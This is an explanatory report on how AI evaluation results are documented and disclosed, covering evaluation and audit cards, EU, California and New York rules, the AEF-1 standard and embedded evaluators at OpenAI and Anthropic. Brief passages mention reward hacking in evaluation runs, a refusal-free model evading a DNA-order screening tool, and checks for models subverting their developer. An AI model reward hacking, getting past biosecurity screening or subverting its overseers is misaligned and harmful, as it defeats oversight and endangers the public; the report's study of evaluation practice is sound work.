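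The system checks whether the record contains the basic settings needed to repeat a test, how many of the 28 fields have an entry, who reported the score, and whether scores from different sources are comparable. It does not give grades. A summary view explains the gaps in plain language for officials and other non-specialists, and a research view lists the missing settings.

It also records exactly which part of a benchmark a score describes. For instance, a claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on "MATH" refers to accuracy on the advanced questions in a version called MATH-500, as reported by the ranking company Artificial Analysis. A reader who compared that score with another model's score on the full MATH benchmark would be comparing different tests.

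The system found large gaps.

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the record contain the basic settings? | At least one is missing for 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
| Does it state the limit on output length? | Missing for 95.6% |
| Does it state the temperature? | Missing for 93.9% |
| How complete is the record for a typical benchmark? | The median is 10.7%, or about three of the 28 fields |
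| Has more than one party reported the score? | Only one has for 98.2% of pairs of model and benchmark |

For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, the collection includes results from both the model's developer and an outsider. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings used to run the model, and the outsiders' records contained only 16.6% of them on average.

When different organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the system's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases (52%). The threshold is the same for every test and ignores random variation, so some of the gaps on small tests may be due to chance. Even so, another evaluator might not reproduce a score that comes from only one source.

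The median of 10.7% probably exaggerates how badly people document benchmarks. The system takes most of its background information from automatically generated descriptions, and it had matched these to only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The median benchmark may well lack a matching description, even if its builders documented it thoroughly in a paper that the system did not use. Developers may also have published the missing settings somewhere the system did not look. The figures are better evidence of what readers can find in one place than of what evaluators have disclosed.

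*Evaluation Cards* is most useful as a first check, because it lets a reader quickly see whether anyone has independently reported a score and whether the settings differed. It cannot show whether a virology test matches a threat model, so the results a developer relies on for a safety claim still need a closer reading.

### Questions about the evaluator

A developer could meet nearly every criterion in STREAM and still disclose little about the people who ran the evaluation. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes recording the evaluators' expertise and background, what they tested and how, their access and resources, how the company selected and paid them, and who reviewed their work. Evaluators would also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

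These facts can change what a score means. Suppose an outside firm, instead of the developer, had run the 60-question test and got 62%. If it had three days and a model with active safeguards, the score might be far below what the model can do. If it had six weeks and a version that does not refuse, the score would be much better evidence of the model's ability. Readers should also know whether the firm depended on the developer for future contracts or needed its permission to publish.

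Staufer and colleagues graded 20 reports from developers and outside evaluators, published between October 2023 and February 2025. They gave 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information. As with STREAM, the grades measure only disclosure. A report could earn a 2 on review by stating that nobody had reviewed the work and explaining why.

| Subject | Average grade out of 2 |
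|---|---|
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| Their access and resources | 0.35 |
| Selection, payment and conflicts of interest | 0.15 |

Twelve reports gave some information about the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background. Only three disclosed anything about how the company selected evaluators, their contracts or their conflicts of interest, and those disclosures were mostly about the people who provided human baselines. Seven gave some information about the evaluators' access, computing power or time.

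These reports are older than most of those discussed above, and a three-point scale hides many differences. METR's 2026 account of GPT-5.6 Sol would score much higher on conflicts of interest, because METR disclosed its ties to OpenAI. Several of the ten experts whom Staufer and colleagues interviewed said that people mostly judge evaluators informally, by their reputation and earlier work, and the averages still help to explain why. Informal judgement may be good enough for specialists who know the handful of organisations involved, but most outside readers don't know them.

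Readers can also check whether the evaluator has published its own account. SecureBio says that when public disclosure is appropriate, it releases a report or statement alongside the company's so that nobody takes its findings out of context. It also publishes corrections. If a company writes that SecureBio "found no significant risk", a reader can compare the two documents to see whether the company dropped a qualification.

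None of the 20 reports specified when its findings would become out of date. Staufer and colleagues suggest that evaluators name the events that would invalidate the findings, such as substantial further training or a change in how people use the model. For the invented test, the developer could promise to rerun the 60 questions if it gave the model access to laboratory databases, because the model scored 62% without any tools.

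## What laws and standards ask evaluators to disclose

STREAM and audit cards are voluntary, but laws in the European Union, California and New York require the largest developers to disclose some information about how they test their models. These duties fall on the developers, while outside evaluators mostly follow voluntary standards and whatever terms they can negotiate.

### What European officials receive

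The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers who break these rules. Developers of the most capable models can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

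A company that signs the Code must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The report must contain all evaluation results relevant to the model's large-scale risks. It must also describe the tasks, scoring, elicitation, and how the scores compare with human baselines where these exist. As the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes, the Code also requires the evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (whether results hold outside the test) and reproducibility.

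The Code also requires developers to give the AI Office at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. If a tenth of a model's runs contained reward hacking, five random runs would include at least one such run only 41% of the time. The Office would need 29 runs for a 95% chance, so its right to ask for more matters more than the minimum.

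The public gets much less. A company has to publish only a summary of its Model Report, and only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The summary describes the results at a high level, and the company can remove sensitive commercial information. Officials who read the full report must by law keep it confidential.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, puts more weight on publication. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also publish a safety framework that explains how it sets and assesses thresholds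 for dangerous capabilities.

A company also sends California's emergency services office a separate summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally. Those summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The company can redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Each violation can cost up to $1 million.

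For the invented 60-question troubleshooting test, the European and Californian duties would work out roughly as follows.

| Information about the test | EU AI Office | Public, under the EU Code | Public, under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result | In full | At most a high-level description | A summary |
| Scoring and elicitation | Yes | Not required | Not required |
| Comparison with human scores | Yes, if there is a baseline | Not required | Not required |
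| Questions and the model's answers | Five random samples, and more on request | Not required | Not required |
| Role of outside evaluators | Their access and resources, and any available reports | Not required | How far they were involved |

The one-line report of a 62% score might therefore satisfy SB 53's requirement to summarize that test's result, but readers would need a fuller report to know which interpretation of the score is correct.

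New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep records of their tests and results detailed enough for a third party to replicate the procedure, though they would not have had to publish them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments. The amended version largely follows California's model of published frameworks and summaries, but nobody can rerun a test from a summary.

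### Where the voluntary standards agree

Standards for evaluators ask for more detail than these public duties do. ISED proposes a minimum list for every evaluator, whether a developer, an outside firm or a government body:

1. The intent of the test and the uses it applies to
2. The methodology, meaning what the evaluator measured and how
3. The version and settings of the model
4. The limitations of the results, including statistical uncertainty
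5. Potential conflicts of interest

ISED's default is to maximise transparency in proportion to the system's risks, and to withhold only dangerous content, attack methods and items that could contaminate future tests. It warns that overly rigid reporting rules may encourage gaming.

Two other documents are aimed at technical staff. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, released a draft of NIST AI 800-2 in January 2026. According to CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft divides its advice into choosing tests, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network's July 2026 guidance, which builds on that draft, tells evaluators to record every change they make while refining a test, the reason for it, and its effect on the results. That record would show whether an evaluator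 had kept adjusting the prompts until the score looked right.

| Standard | Who it is for | Main omission |
|---|---|---|
| ISED's minimum list | All evaluators | Human baselines, thresholds set in advance, and the time and access an outside evaluator had |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Technical staff who run benchmarks | Any evaluation that is not an automated benchmark |
| International Network guidance | Outside evaluators who use existing automated tests | How to interpret results, and tests of agents, safeguards or help to human users |
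| AEF-1 | Outside evaluators and the companies they assess | Some recent or prospective ties to those companies |

They agree that evaluators should state what a test is for, how it was run and on which model. None of them makes publishing the whole test the norm. The omissions matter most for tests used to support safety claims, because some of those are trials with human participants, which neither technical document covers. For tests of agents, the International Network refers evaluators to the NIST draft and several other documents.

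ISED also points evaluators to a reporting template from CAISI, whose own reports show how much detail a government evaluator can publish. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), about a Chinese open model, labels each benchmark as public or private, gives standard errors, and puts the developer's claims next to CAISI's results. To check its setup, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's reported scores on two public tests. It also disclosed that scores on the mathematics tests were 5% to 10% lower without a special prompt from Z.ai.

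Z.ai placed its model GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding. CAISI disagreed because GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software test CAISI built. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of translating programs into other programming languages, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. The standard errors imply a gap of about 7 to 31 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But CAISI's description of PortBench does not give the number of tasks, and outsiders cannot check whether the tasks are sound.

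### AEF-1 and the terms of an evaluation

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, sets minimum conditions for the relationship between an outside evaluator and a developer. The conditions cover access and resources, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, transparency about methods, and the handling of sensitive information. They matter because an evaluator can describe a test perfectly and still have had too little time to run it. Evaluators publish a checklist showing which conditions they met.

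The checklist has already revealed how little time one evaluator had, which a score would not show. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test Astra before its release, although under AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio received four and reduced the scope of its work, so any low score from those days is weak evidence that the model lacks a skill. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

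Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticizes AEF-1's rules on independence. The checklist covers whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not whether they have just left or are about to join. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. In a METR assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, and METR could still answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment.

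That is a gap in the checklist, though AEF-1 also has a general rule that evaluators must disclose relevant conflicts of interest, which should cover a job offer. In the example, readers could learn about the talks from METR's disclosures, which Bak-Coleman links to. Readers are more likely to miss such talks when an evaluator answers only the checklist's specific questions. Adding a question about the past four years and any current job talks would take very little effort.

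An evaluator's need for future access is harder to address. Bak-Coleman argues that a company can influence today's findings simply because the evaluator wants to be invited back. METR has acknowledged that its access to unreleased models and free use of products encourage "a cordial relationship" with AI companies. It has also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some of their staff and that some people on one project had close personal relationships with company employees. Disclosure lets readers take such ties into account but doesn't remove them. The field is small, so banning everyone with past ties would exclude many of the people who know how to do the work.

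### What SecureBio publishes on its own

When SecureBio, which helped to write AEF-1, publishes its own report on a model, it discloses whether the developer paid for the work and which versions of the model it tested. The developer sees the report before publication and can mark confidential business information for removal, but cannot remove unfavourable results. If SecureBio redacts anything, it states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

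SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* shows how much an evaluator can publish about dangerous skills without releasing the tasks. OpenAI switched off its biological content filters for the assessment. SecureBio tested both a version close to the one OpenAI planned to release and a "railfree" version without trained refusals. On World-Class Bio, its test of very rare biological knowledge, Sol scored 68%, about nine points higher than GPT-5.5. SecureBio also reported Sol's scores on three knowledge tests run without OpenAI's Codex harness, so readers can compare setups.

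In SecureBio's most sensitive test, an agent tries to design genetic sequences that get past the screening tools of companies that make DNA to order. SecureBio reported that the railfree version usually evaded one commercial tool, using a known method that would be inconvenient in practice. The version meant for release refused the task. This account gives readers the result, the conditions and a reason not to overreact without revealing the method.

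SecureBio also published a result that was awkward for OpenAI. After the limited release, SecureBio tested whether Sol's safeguards could tell dangerous biological requests from harmless ones. Sol answered 99% of the safe requests but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best systems refuse more than 90%. A developer writing its own summary could easily have emphasized the 99% figure.

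SecureBio gives developers only summary statistics, so that they cannot tune their models to particular tasks. It also withholds solutions from them and keeps holdout items that it shares with nobody outside. These are sensible protections against contamination, but they prevent outsiders from using item-level data to make paired comparisons and find faulty items. An independent reviewer with confidential access could do that checking and publish an attestation.

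### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a company for an extended period with access like an employee's. Sam Altman committed OpenAI to this on September 12. Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture that month. On September 29, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes working with an independent auditor or evaluator.

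Researchers quickly set out what would make such arrangements credible. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of September 18 with more than 100 signatories, lists five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent of the companies, control what they write and disclose conflicts of interest.
2. Companies bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them report disagreements.
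3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access.
4. Companies do not retaliate against unflattering conclusions.
5. Evaluators have the same access as highly privileged employees doing comparable work.

Accenture appears not to meet the first condition. The letter rules out evaluators that have other significant business with the company, and Accenture also helps promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict.

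The third condition helps outsiders more than the fifth, though the fifth has attracted the most attention. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) gives the reason in its title. If an evaluator can read every transcript but publish only its conclusion, the public still has to take that conclusion on trust.

METR assessed Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 using the company's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. During the assessment, one evaluator was in job talks with Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. METR acknowledged that the report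 therefore lacks transparency about its evidence and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up, which would worsen the risks METR was studying. The open letter might not have prevented these redactions. It allows redactions to protect intellectual property and public safety, as long as the process is time-limited, and Anthropic's reasons fit both. The most useful evidence about a frontier model will often be commercially valuable, so an exception for trade secrets can let developers withhold much of what outsiders need.

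### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their first assessments focus more on how models behave during training and internal use than on capability scores. The agreements still show what terms a company will accept when no law sets them.

| Condition in the open letter | OpenAI's terms |
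|---|---|
| Several organisations with different expertise | Four, each with its own focus |
| Access like that of highly privileged employees | Some of the same resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on the assessment |
| Direct and candid conversations with relevant staff | OpenAI selects the staff with whom Apollo can speak |
| Publication of findings and evidence, with narrow redactions | Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |

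Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for reserving the right to approve many of the researchers and giving each organisation different terms. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the access falls short of Altman's promise.

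Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing what OpenAI employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee mentioned that the company had dropped a test after a bad result, for example, Apollo would need a record of the decision or OpenAI's confirmation to report it. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could still disclose the refusal and explain how it limited its conclusions, so readers would at least know that something was missing.

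The design of Apollo's assessment should also help outsiders. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. One of the four claims in the OpenAI assessment is that models have not attempted to subvert the company during internal use. A single confirmed attempt would disprove this claim, so it is much easier to judge than a general statement that OpenAI's safeguards are strong.

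Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire will now examine the models of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but, as Bak-Coleman points out, would not bar the arrangement because of it. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, so it is unclear how much Goodfire will publish.

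European officials are considering what embedded evaluators should be free to publish. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of November 27 invites proposals for an AI Office workshop in January 2027. The questions include which publication rights would be reasonable, on what grounds and for how long a developer might redact or delay a report, and whether the report should state how redactions affect its conclusions. SecureBio already states this voluntarily in its reports.
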